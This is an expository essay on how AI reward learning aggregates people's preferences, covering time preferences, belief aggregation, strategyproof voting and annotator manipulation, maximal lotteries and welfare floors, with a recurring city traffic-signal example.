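Choosing people at random gives no extra weight to those with more at stake. If a few people care strongly about something that nearly everyone else mildly opposes, the random procedure mostly follows the mild majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of total welfare has no upper limit. They let some people's utilities be far larger than others' and measure gains over a coin toss, so their result does not conflict with the limits on distortion.

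They found no losses of that kind when they compared the random procedure with the welfare-maximising model on real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, self-driving-car dilemmas and chatbot responses. In the kidney and food data, people's preferences mostly agreed in direction but differed in strength, so the random procedure lost only a limited share of the possible welfare. The chatbot data, from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset, contained more conflict. Some of these people would have done better with responses chosen at random than with either pooled training or the welfare-maximising model.

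## When people differ in patience or in what they expect

When an option's benefits arrive over several years, its value to a person depends on how patient they are. When its results are uncertain, its value also depends on what they expect to happen. A city that adds up people's utilities therefore also combines their patience and their forecasts, both of which are hard to combine.

### Why averaged patience leads to reversals

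Suppose the city can resurface the noisy road this summer or wait a year for a better surface. Everyone agrees that the ordinary surface is worth 10 when it is laid and the better one 14. Half the people have a discount factor of 0.9 for each year of delay, and the other half 0.5.

| Years away | Patient half | Impatient half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
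| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

On the average weights, the better surface in a year is worth 14 × 0.70 = 9.8 today, less than the 10 from the ordinary surface now, so the city resurfaces now. If the same choice is two years away, the ordinary surface is worth 10 × 0.53 = 5.3 today and the better one 14 × 0.43 = 6.0, so the city plans to wait for the better one. After two years, it again faces 10 now or 14 in a year, and it chooses the ordinary surface instead.

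The group's choice can change over time even though each person's preference stays the same. The patient half would always wait, and the impatient half never would. The impatient half cares so little about distant years that the patient half's view dominates any plan for them, but when those years arrive, the two halves count equally again.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the problem extends beyond averages. If people's discount factors differ, any smooth formula that combines their utilities and respects their unanimous preferences is either time-inconsistent or follows only one person's preferences. Voting doesn't help, because majority preferences over spending plans cycle unless the range of plans is very narrow. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, similarly showed that collective preferences treat a delay differently depending on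 when it starts, unless everyone has the same constant discount rate.

Giving the software a single compromise discount factor of 0.7 makes its choices consistent, but they can go against a preference everyone shares. Suppose a project gives each person a benefit of 4.7 now, a loss of 14 next year and a benefit of 10 the year after. The patient half, with a discount factor of 0.9, values it at 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2. The impatient half, with a factor of 0.5, values it at 4.7 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.2, so everyone wants it. With a factor of 0.7, its value is 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2, so the software rejects it.

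Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose payments for groups whose members differed in patience. Three quarters of them favoured the present in the way the average does, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the participants made only one-off choices. To find out whether people abandon their plans, an experimenter would have to ask them again later.

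### Rewards that depend on history

A standard reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the current situation and the action taken. Pitis (2023) proved in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that no such reward can consistently combine objectives with different discount factors. He assumed that the collective judgement follows expected utility, gives every objective some influence, and is indifferent between options that are equally good under every objective.

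If the patient half of the city is indifferent between two plans for next year onwards, only the impatient half's view can affect the collective judgement, which must then apply a discount factor of 0.5 to the difference between the plans. If the impatient half is indifferent instead, the factor must be 0.9. A standard reward has only one discount factor for each situation and action, so it cannot fit both cases.

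Pitis illustrates the problem using the example of a person who values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the choice is the same, so a person who ignores the past puts off work every day and ends up playing forever, which is worth the least of the three.

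The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person starts work. The software needs to store only one extra number for each objective. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two investors receive identical rewards but have discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. Neither investor's favourite strategy has the highest total value, and software acting for both needs a memory.

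### What it costs to keep to a plan

Millner and Heal derive the same adjustment for groups of people. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes a further requirement, that society judge the future in the same way every year. Without it, a city can give everyone a say and still keep to its plans, provided that the weight on each group after τ years is proportional to

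(starting weight) × (discount factor)^τ.

In the resurfacing example, the patient half has 76% of the weight after two years. Waiting for the better surface is then worth about 11.3, against 10 for the ordinary one, so the city waits as planned. But the patient half's share keeps growing, reaching 95% after five years and 99.7% after ten.

Whether this is fair depends on who is affected. Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters who inherit a fortune, one impatient and one patient. A planner splits it equally, and ten years later the impatient twin has spent most of her share. A planner who ignored the past would split what remained equally again, taking the patient twin's savings to pay for her sister's spending. Most people would probably want the planner to keep the original division. An inheritance also allows an easier solution, because each twin can spend her own half at her own pace, but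 a city can't divide a road surface that way.

The argument is much weaker when the population changes. An impatient person who moves to the city in ten years will have had none of the early benefits that justified giving impatient people less weight later. Millner and Heal think that in practice each generation is likely to decide afresh by its own views. Pitis warns that strict consistency makes the first generation a dictator over all later ones.

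Pitis suggests two compromises. The software could reset the weights after a set number of steps, although in the work example this means another day of play after every reset. Or it could gradually reduce the old plan's influence by mixing the weights carried over from it with the ones a new planner would choose. Pitis tested this second method on a person who gradually comes to value play only as a treat once every ten days.

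| Share of the old weights kept at each step | Resulting plan | Value by the first day's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 50% | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 90% | Play for 1 day, work for 14, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 98% | Play for 1 day, work for 50, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 100% | Play for 1 day, then work forever | 3.200 |

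Keeping 98% leaves the first planner almost as well off, because that planner hardly cares about the distant future, and it still lets the later preferences take over eventually. For a city, gradual forgetting looks like the best of these options, but someone has to choose the rate, and each generation would probably like its own decisions to last longer than its predecessors' did. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) lists both the treatment of the distant past and differences in patience among the open problems for automated control.

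### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, but people in a city disagree about what a new signal programme will do. One natural response is to average their probabilities as well as their utilities, then choose the option with the highest expected utility under those averages.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that deriving a group's beliefs only from people's beliefs, and its values only from people's values, cannot work in general. If such a procedure must also keep any belief that everyone shares and satisfy the Pareto condition, the group's beliefs have to be those of a single person. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes his similar 1995 theorem, in which the strongest form of the Pareto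 condition rules out even dictatorship.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows how the conflict arises with an example of two gentlemen who can fight a duel or call it off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer to fight. But whoever wins, their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4. A sum of utilities therefore rejects the duel whatever probabilities society uses, even though both men prefer it, which violates the Pareto condition.

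Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life, and the rest because they expect it to preserve that way of life. He argues that such agreement gives an observer no reason to build the bridge, even if everyone is perfectly rational. A traffic survey could easily miss the same problem, since drivers might support a programme because they expect it to bring more cars through, and residents because they expect fewer. To detect this, the city has to ask people what they expect as well as what they want.

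Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken the Pareto condition. Society has to respect a unanimous preference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of their possible results. This covers a fair coin toss but not the duel. They prove that the weaker condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The two sets of weights need not match, so the city could give traffic engineers extra weight only on forecasts.

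### When averaging forecasts goes wrong

Even averaging beliefs on their own can lead to mistakes. Mongin describes an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each privately draw a ball and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who drew a white ball assumes that the other person probably drew a black one and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", both drew white balls and the total is two, but the average of their forecasts strongly favours an odd total.

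If the two had shared their evidence first, both would have been right. This is a good reason to let people exchange evidence before surveying them for forecasts. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection, that the weaker condition of Gilboa and colleagues can commit society to a unanimous preference that people would drop if they pooled what they know.

*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) lets society keep a set of weighted averages of people's beliefs instead of just one. But allowing a range of beliefs does not eliminate spurious unanimity. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians accept the same range of probabilities. A rule that respects their agreement would choose a reform, although their average utility is higher under the status quo at every probability in the range. *When is it (im)possible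 to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility theorem that applies even when society can treat people's beliefs flexibly.

### More weight for whoever predicted better

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and lets each party judge a policy by its own beliefs. He has in mind two nations, or perhaps a couple, who build one machine to act for both of them. He proves that if no other policy is to look better to both parties, the machine must adjust their weights as events unfold:

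new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to what happened.

Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and something happens that one thought 80% likely and the other 20%. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the same party assigns 80% to a second event that happens, and the other again assigns 20%, the ratio becomes 16 to 1. The better forecaster gains influence over the machine's goals as well as its predictions.

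The rule follows from a trade that both parties want to make at the start, in which each gives up influence in futures it thinks unlikely for influence in futures it thinks likely. Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake if the tint is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which beats the 20 from sharing, but no fixed weights would lead the robot to divide the cake this way.

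But this bet looks a lot like the duel. Whatever the camera shows, one of them gets no cake, and their utilities add up to 30 instead of the 40 they would have from sharing. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They would count unanimity only if a single belief could justify everyone's preference. The cake bet fails this test, because Alice should accept it only if red is more than 2/3 likely and Bob only if red is less than 1/3 likely.

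### Whether citizens would accept such a rule

There seems to be no survey asking people whether they would accept this rule, but the traffic example suggests that many would not. Suppose drivers put the chance that traffic will fall next year at 20%, bus riders at 50% and residents at 80%, and that everyone's utilities stay the same either way. If traffic doesn't fall, Critch's rule cuts the residents' share of the weight from 25% to 9%. The software then switches from quiet streets, which now score 4.0, to fast traffic, which scores 7.0. The residents lose sleep because they made a bad forecast, even though the noise bothers them as much as before.

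They would also have had reason to object in advance, because by their own forecast the arrangement is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 12 = 26.4 to them, compared with 30 if the weights had stayed fixed at the population shares. Bus riders also expect to lose, and only the drivers expect to gain. Critch's theorem guarantees that no other policy looks better to everyone, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that everyone gains. He points out that a policy serving only one party would meet this standard, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights.

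The rule makes most sense for parties who can walk away, such as two governments that would otherwise build rival systems. They can refuse a bet they don't like, and a machine that settles their disagreements in a way both find attractive may persuade them to cooperate. Residents of a street, by contrast, can't opt out of its traffic lights. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is unrealistic for a large population. Some groups would have less access to traffic data, and the rule would reduce their influence as a result. Pitis adds that the bargain is bad for society when the machine is better informed than the people it serves.

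A city could instead let predictive success change only the weights on people's forecasts, leaving the weights on their interests fixed. Suppose it starts with an equal average of two forecasts, one giving an event an 80% chance and the other 20%. If the event happens, then by ordinary probability theory the city should weight the two sides' later forecasts 4 to 1 in favor of the side that said 80%. The city would have to turn down some bets that everyone wanted to make, but that seems a minor drawback given the outcomes in the duel and cake examples.

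## Strategic answers and rules that resist them

So far we have assumed that people report their preferences honestly. But someone who knows how the city will combine the answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain this way, whatever other people report.

The Borda count is not strategyproof. In the traffic example, it gives bus priority 110 points per 100 people, fast traffic 105 and quiet streets 85. Suppose 10 of the 40 drivers falsely rank bus priority last, behind quiet streets. Bus priority loses 10 points and quiet streets gains 10, so fast traffic, the drivers' favourite programme, wins with 105 points to 100 for bus priority and 95 for quiet streets.

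If all 40 drivers do the same, fast traffic still has 105 points, but bus priority falls to 70 and quiet streets rises to 125. The drivers then get the programme they like least. The trick works only if at least 6 and at most 19 of them use it, so they need a good idea of how everyone else will vote.

Other groups can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If 6 residents put fast traffic above quiet streets, fast traffic beats bus priority, the residents' last choice, by 111 to 110. If the bus riders expect 10 drivers to lie, 11 riders can rank quiet streets first so that quiet streets beats fast traffic by 106 to 105.

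Rewards fitted to pooled comparisons follow the Borda count, so annotators have the same incentive to answer strategically as voters under that rule. An and Du therefore treat data collection as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for people who may act strategically.

### Why nearly every voting rule is open to manipulation

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a limit on voting rules that accept any rankings, always pick a single winner and have at least three possible winners. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that such a rule can be strategyproof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

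The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Given a strategyproof rule, we can construct a collective ranking by moving each pair of options to the top of everyone's ballot and seeing which one wins. This ranking satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If everyone's order of fast traffic and bus priority stays fixed, and people change where they put quiet streets one at a time, the winner can't switch from bus priority to fast traffic. The person whose change switched the winner would prefer one of the two and could get it by submitting whichever ballot produces it, which a strategyproof rule doesn't allow. By Arrow's theorem, the ranking must then have a dictator, who also dictates the winner.

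The lying drivers exploited this weakness. They still ranked fast traffic above bus priority, but by moving quiet streets in their rankings, they changed which of the two ranked higher overall.

Asking for numbers instead of rankings does not prevent strategic answers, because Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers other kinds of ballot. When the city adds up reported utilities, quiet streets beats fast traffic by 8.9 to 7.0. If the drivers claim that fast traffic is worth 15 to them instead of 10, it wins with 9.0.

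### Leaving the result to chance

Strategyproofness is slightly less restrictive for rules that use chance. In 1977 Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that uses chance and relies only on rankings amounts to a lottery over simpler rules. Each simpler rule either depends on only one person's ranking or has only two possible outcomes.

For example, the city could draw two of the three programmes at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but even if everyone ranked fast traffic first, the draw would leave it out a third of the time. If the rule must always choose an option that everyone ranks first, the only rule left is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and picks that person's favourite. Voters have no reason to lie under this rule because a ballot matters only if the city draws it, and in that case an honest ballot gets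 the voter their favourite.

In the traffic example, random dictatorship picks fast traffic 40% of the time, bus priority 35% and quiet streets 25%. The average utility is 6.95, compared with 8.9 if the city always chose quiet streets.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton collect several objections to random dictatorship in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Gibbard himself thought it left too much to chance. The economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle a major decision for many others. People may also trust their colleagues' judgement more than a random stranger's. These objections are weaker for traffic signals, because the city could draw a new person every day, so each group would get roughly its share of days over a year.

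### Exaggerating a reported weight

People could propose weights for the reward instead of voting on programmes. Suppose five people want noise to be weighted at 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. If the person who wants 50% asks for 100%, the mean rises from 34% to 44%, closer to what they want, but the median stays at 30%.

A general principle used by Wojtowicz and colleagues explains the difference. A method is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect faces a menu of results that depends only on other people's answers, and the method picks that person's favourite from it. Here the other four proposals are 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%, so the fifth person's menu is every median from 20% to 30%. Someone who wants 50% gets 30% by answering honestly, and no other answer would bring the median closer to 50%.

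The median is strategyproof when people vote on a single number and their preferences are single-peaked around an ideal value. Their preferences may not be single-peaked if they care about the programme the software chooses rather than the weight itself. Suppose raising the weight on noise switches the software from fast traffic to bus priority and then to quiet streets, and residents like bus priority least. A resident who expects the median to land in the bus range might propose a very low weight, hoping to pull the median down into the fast-traffic range.

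The median can also leave a large minority with nothing. In an example from *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019), 100 voters want to spend a whole budget on one project and 99 want to spend it all on another, and the median gives everything to the first. The economist Hervé Moulin had shown in 1980 that the rule remains strategyproof if fixed artificial answers, known as phantoms, are added before taking the median. With one more phantom than there are voters, spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, the two projects get almost exactly half each. Freeman and colleagues prove that, with two options, this is the only strategyproof rule that divides the money in proportion to support when each voter wants to fund only one option, provided that the rule treats voters alike and its result does not jump abruptly as their answers change.

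### Why medians may not add to one

With three or more criteria, the median weights may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people each split the weight equally between two criteria. One chooses travel time and bus delay, another travel time and noise, and the third bus delay and noise. The median for each criterion is 50%, so the medians add up to 150%.

The obvious remedy is to rescale the medians, but this makes lying worthwhile again. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, give an example with five voters:

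| Voter | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| D | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| E | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Rescaled to 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

If voter A instead proposes 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. Rescaling them gives 20, 20 and 60, which is what A wanted.

Freeman and colleagues avoid rescaling by moving the phantoms up from zero until the medians add up to 100%. Every rule of this kind is strategyproof if people judge a result by the sum of its differences from their own proposal across all the criteria. One version divides the weight in proportion to the votes when each voter wants all of it on a single criterion. In other cases, it may choose a result that the city could improve for some people without making it worse for anyone. The only version without that fault heavily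 favours the majority, so the city has to choose between proportionality and efficiency.

### What averaging does to a minority

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed fitting a list of feature weights to each participant's answers, then averaging the lists to decide new cases. Feffer and colleagues studied this averaging method.

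In the simplified version that Feffer and colleagues analyse, everyone in the majority has one list of weights and everyone in the minority another. Both lists have the same overall length, and the cases vary equally in every direction. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases. Their formula gives these results for a minority of 30%:

| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
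|---|---|
| 17% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 25.8% |
| 83% | 12.5% |
| 94% | 4.3% |

When the lists point in nearly opposite directions, averaging cancels most of the minority's weights, and what remains points almost entirely the majority's way.

If people report strategically, the majority can submit a false list that completely cancels the minority's influence. With a 30% minority, the two groups' reports can be stable only if the groups disagree on less than about 86% of cases, and the majority then wins every dispute. Above that level, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

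Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this requires no coordination within the groups, as long as individuals know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. That is a lot for an ordinary participant to know. A single answer among millions also hardly moves the average, so few people would have much reason to work out which false answer would help them most.

Taking the median of each weight would make the method strategyproof in this setting, but the median would always equal the majority's weight, so the majority would win every dispute even if everyone answered honestly. Random dictatorship would give the minority a 30% chance of deciding the outcome.

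### When annotators want to steer the model

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who care about how the trained model behaves. Each annotator compares a fixed set of examples and has a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. An annotator can answer as if their weights were different.

Suppose one annotator cares only about speed and another cares only about quiet, equally strongly. Programme A scores ½ on both, while programme B scores ¾ on speed and 0 on quiet. If the developer adds the two fitted rewards, A wins by 1 to ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike quiet as much as the second likes it, their reported views on quiet cancel out. B then wins by ¾ to ½, which raises the first annotator's real utility from ½ to ¾.

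A single annotator can do far more damage by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. An option with a lot of that feature can then win even if it is almost worthless to everyone, including that annotator.

Strategyproofness also sharply limits the total welfare a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, no strategyproof method, even one that uses chance, can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose 100 annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, but all like the same second option nearly as much. Following one annotator produces a total of about 1, while choosing the shared second option produces nearly 100. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method without chance must either follow one annotator or choose between only two options, so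 it cannot reliably find the compromise.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and accept a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Fit a separate list of feature weights to each annotator's answers.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each list.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across annotators, considering every combination of lists within those margins.
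4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most that an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. It is also higher if the comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the model could adopt. Leaving out such factors, the loss of average welfare is at most proportional to

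√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. A developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant. The guarantee still includes the extra factor of k even if all the annotators have identical tastes.

The added assumption is that the model can set each feature's average level independently. This makes it safe to take a separate median for each feature, but it fits traffic signals poorly, because less noise usually means slower traffic.

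The guarantee also relies on the median being close to the average when there are many annotators. This assumption is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly on both sides of the average, but not if a minority cares far more than everyone else. If the city replaced bus priority with quiet streets, drivers would lose 5 points each, bus riders would lose 6 and residents would gain 30. The average change would be a gain of 3.4 points but the median would be a loss of 5, and collecting more answers would not close that gap.

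### A separate vote on every question

Wojtowicz and colleagues give up information about how strongly people feel and settle each question by a vote. People report their feature weights, but the system uses them only to determine which of two answers each person would prefer. The method is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. Each vote affects only its own question, and exaggerating one's weights has no effect.

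This setting allows more rules than Gibbard's 1977 result does, because people's utilities are weighted sums of features and add up over separate two-way questions. For example, the system could follow the majority on each question. A city choosing one of three programmes does not have this extra freedom.

If the system instead gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the votes, the result is a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with random responses can give each person the same expected utility as drawing one person's model at random, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The developer therefore does not have to store a model for each person.

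Ordinary pooled training already matches a random annotator on average, so it is strategyproof too if annotators always choose the answer they prefer. That seems to contradict the drivers' success under the Borda count. The difference is in how the software uses the reward. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two of the three programmes, with each pair equally common. The table shows the drivers' average utility:

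| How the software chooses | All drivers honest | 10 of the 40 drivers lie |
|---|---|---|
| With the fitted probabilities | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Always the higher reward | 6.7 | 8.3 |

If the software chooses according to the fitted probabilities, the lie only makes it choose quiet streets over bus priority more often, which the drivers dislike. If it always picks the programme with the higher reward, the lie changes which programme comes first.

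Even with the fitted probabilities, annotators can gain by misreporting if their honest answers would be somewhat random, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who would normally choose their preferred answer 75% of the time has more influence if they choose it every time.

### What random dictatorship costs

Random dictatorship can in theory lose any amount of welfare, but its losses were smaller on the four sets of real choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied. The table gives each loss as a share of the most that any model could gain over a coin toss. The last column gives the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides of a question.

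| Choices | Welfare lost | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues call the losses limited, which is fair compared with the worst case, but 42% is still a large loss. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. The food data came from only 19 people, so that figure in particular may not apply elsewhere.

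Random dictatorship does much less well in the traffic example. If a random citizen decides between each pair of programmes, average utility is 6.99, compared with 7.13 for tossing a coin and 8.27 for always choosing the better programme. It does worse than chance because the residents, who have so much at stake, have few votes. A designer who wants to protect them needs an additional rule, such as a minimum level of welfare for each group.

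### How much manipulation to expect

In an experiment by Puppe and Rollmann, groups of five divided a budget among three projects. Under the mean, participants tended to make extreme proposals when they could easily see that exaggerating would help. Under the rescaled median, nobody found the kind of lie that voter A could use in the example above. Participants were more honest than under the mean but less honest than expected from theory, and some misreported when an honest answer would have served them just as well. The rescaled median also produced higher total welfare.

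In a public consultation, unlike in a laboratory group of five, one person acting alone has almost no chance of changing the result. In a city of 100,000 people, more than 5,000 drivers would have to rank bus priority last to change the Borda result, and 20,000 would be too many. A drivers' association could plausibly organise enough of them, though it would have trouble limiting the number. The campaign over lung allocation, in which many public comments repeated the same template, shows that groups can coordinate their responses, though not that anyone lied about their preferences.

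Ratings are probably more vulnerable to strategic answers than rankings, because people can exaggerate them without knowing how others will vote. Respondents can easily see that giving a favourite the top mark and everything else the bottom mark will raise its relative standing when ratings are averaged. Small pools of annotators are also more at risk than large surveys, because each person supplies a larger share of the data.

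The city could try to prevent manipulation by keeping its rule secret, but then people could not check how it had used their answers, and insiders would still know the rule. A strategyproof rule doesn't need to be secret. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that under random dictatorship, people do best by answering honestly even if they don't know how much weight their answers carry, as long as the designer fixes the weights in advance. People who understand the rule then have no advantage over those who just say what they want.

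If the city decides that this protection reduces welfare too much, it can at least calculate, before acting on a result, how many coordinated ballots would overturn it. With the Borda count in the traffic example, 6 in every 100 ballots would be enough.

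## Protecting groups that a single average would override

Each traffic programme gives one group a utility of 0. Maximising a weighted sum selects a single programme, so one group gets nothing, even if it is 40% of the city. A city that finds this unacceptable has to change the objective or stop giving everyone the same programme.

### A lottery that no rival can beat

One alternative does without a reward. Let M(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Imagine a game in which two players each name an option, and the player who named x wins M(x, y) points from the player who named y. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that never loses this game on average:

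Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y.

Such a lottery always exists because the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn.

In the traffic example, fast traffic beats bus priority by 30 percentage points, bus priority beats quiet streets by 50, and quiet streets beats fast traffic by 20. When three options form a cycle like this, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The result is 50% fast traffic, 20% bus priority and 30% quiet streets. Compared with always choosing fast traffic, the lottery gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 points from quiet streets and loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 from bus priority, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against each of the other two programmes. Bus priority, the Borda winner, gets the smallest share because the vote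 between its rivals was the closest.

On average, drivers get 6.0 points from this lottery, bus riders 3.2 and residents 15.0. The population average is 7.3, compared with 8.9 for running quiet streets all the time.

The maximal lottery divides the time among the options only because the majorities form a cycle. If one option beats each of the others, the lottery always picks it. In a choice between two options, 51% of the people therefore get their way every time, so maximal lotteries handle cycles well but protect permanent minorities poorly.

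A language model can give too many possible answers to list, so Nash learning from human feedback uses training to approximate the lottery. Developers fit a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, without converting the predictions into scores. They then train the language model against versions of itself, aiming for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that this method approximates a maximal lottery.

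### Why the lottery limits the loss of welfare

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* why Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people's answers follow them with a precision of 5.

If a person gets d more utility from one option than from another, their chance of choosing it minus their chance of rejecting it is between 0.987d and 2.5d. So when the lottery's option is worth u to them and a rival's is worth v, the margin in the lottery's favour is at most

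2.5u − 0.987v.

A maximal lottery never loses on average, so averaging over everyone shows that 2.5 times the lottery's average utility is at least 0.987 times any rival's. No rival can therefore have more than 2.5/0.987 = 2.53 times the lottery's average utility, and 2.53 is the best possible distortion at this precision. The guarantee covers only the population's average, so a small group could still do much worse.

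Near-duplicates remain a problem. An exact copy of an option just shares the original's probability, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery however closely it resembles the original. Suppose people prefer response A to response C by 51 to 49, so the lottery always picks A. Developers then add a near-copy of A that beats A by 52 to 48 but loses to C by 51 to 49. The three responses now form a cycle, and C's probability jumps from 0 to 50%. Giving less weight to similar responses protects a fitted reward from this problem, but that fix has no obvious counterpart for the lottery because the game uses only the margins.

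### Whether people would accept chance

Courts choose jurors by lot, and some oversubscribed schools allocate places that way, in both cases among people with equal claims. Drawing lots between policies is harder to defend, because the people whose policy loses may think it was better, and a majority may agree with them. An official could also repeat a draw in private until it gave the result they preferred.

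For traffic signals, the city can avoid most of these objections by publishing a timetable that gives fast traffic half the days, bus priority a fifth and quiet streets the rest. Nobody has to trust a draw, and every group can see when its turn comes. For a chatbot, whether answers can vary depends on the question. Few people would mind if it suggested different poems to different users, but users would have good reason to complain if it gave two people in the same position different answers about whether they qualified for a benefit.

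### A minimum for everyone

With a welfare floor, the software still maximises the weighted sum, but it must give each person or group a minimum level of welfare. The table shows the effect on the traffic example if the software can divide its time among the programmes and every group has the same floor.

| Floor for each group | Time on fast / bus / quiet (%) | Utility of drivers / bus riders / residents | Population average |
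|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 4.0 / 30.0 | 8.90 |
| 2 | 20 / 0 / 80 | 2.0 / 3.2 / 26.4 | 8.52 |
| 4 | 30 / 20 / 50 | 4.0 / 4.0 / 18.6 | 7.65 |
| 6.25 (about the highest possible) | 33 / 59 / 8 | 6.25 / 6.25 / 6.25 | 6.25 |

A low floor reduces the average only slightly here. Raising the floor by the first 2 points lowers the average by 0.38, the next 2 points lower it by another 0.87, and the last 2.25 by another 1.40. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, each further point lowers the average by at least as much as the point before it.

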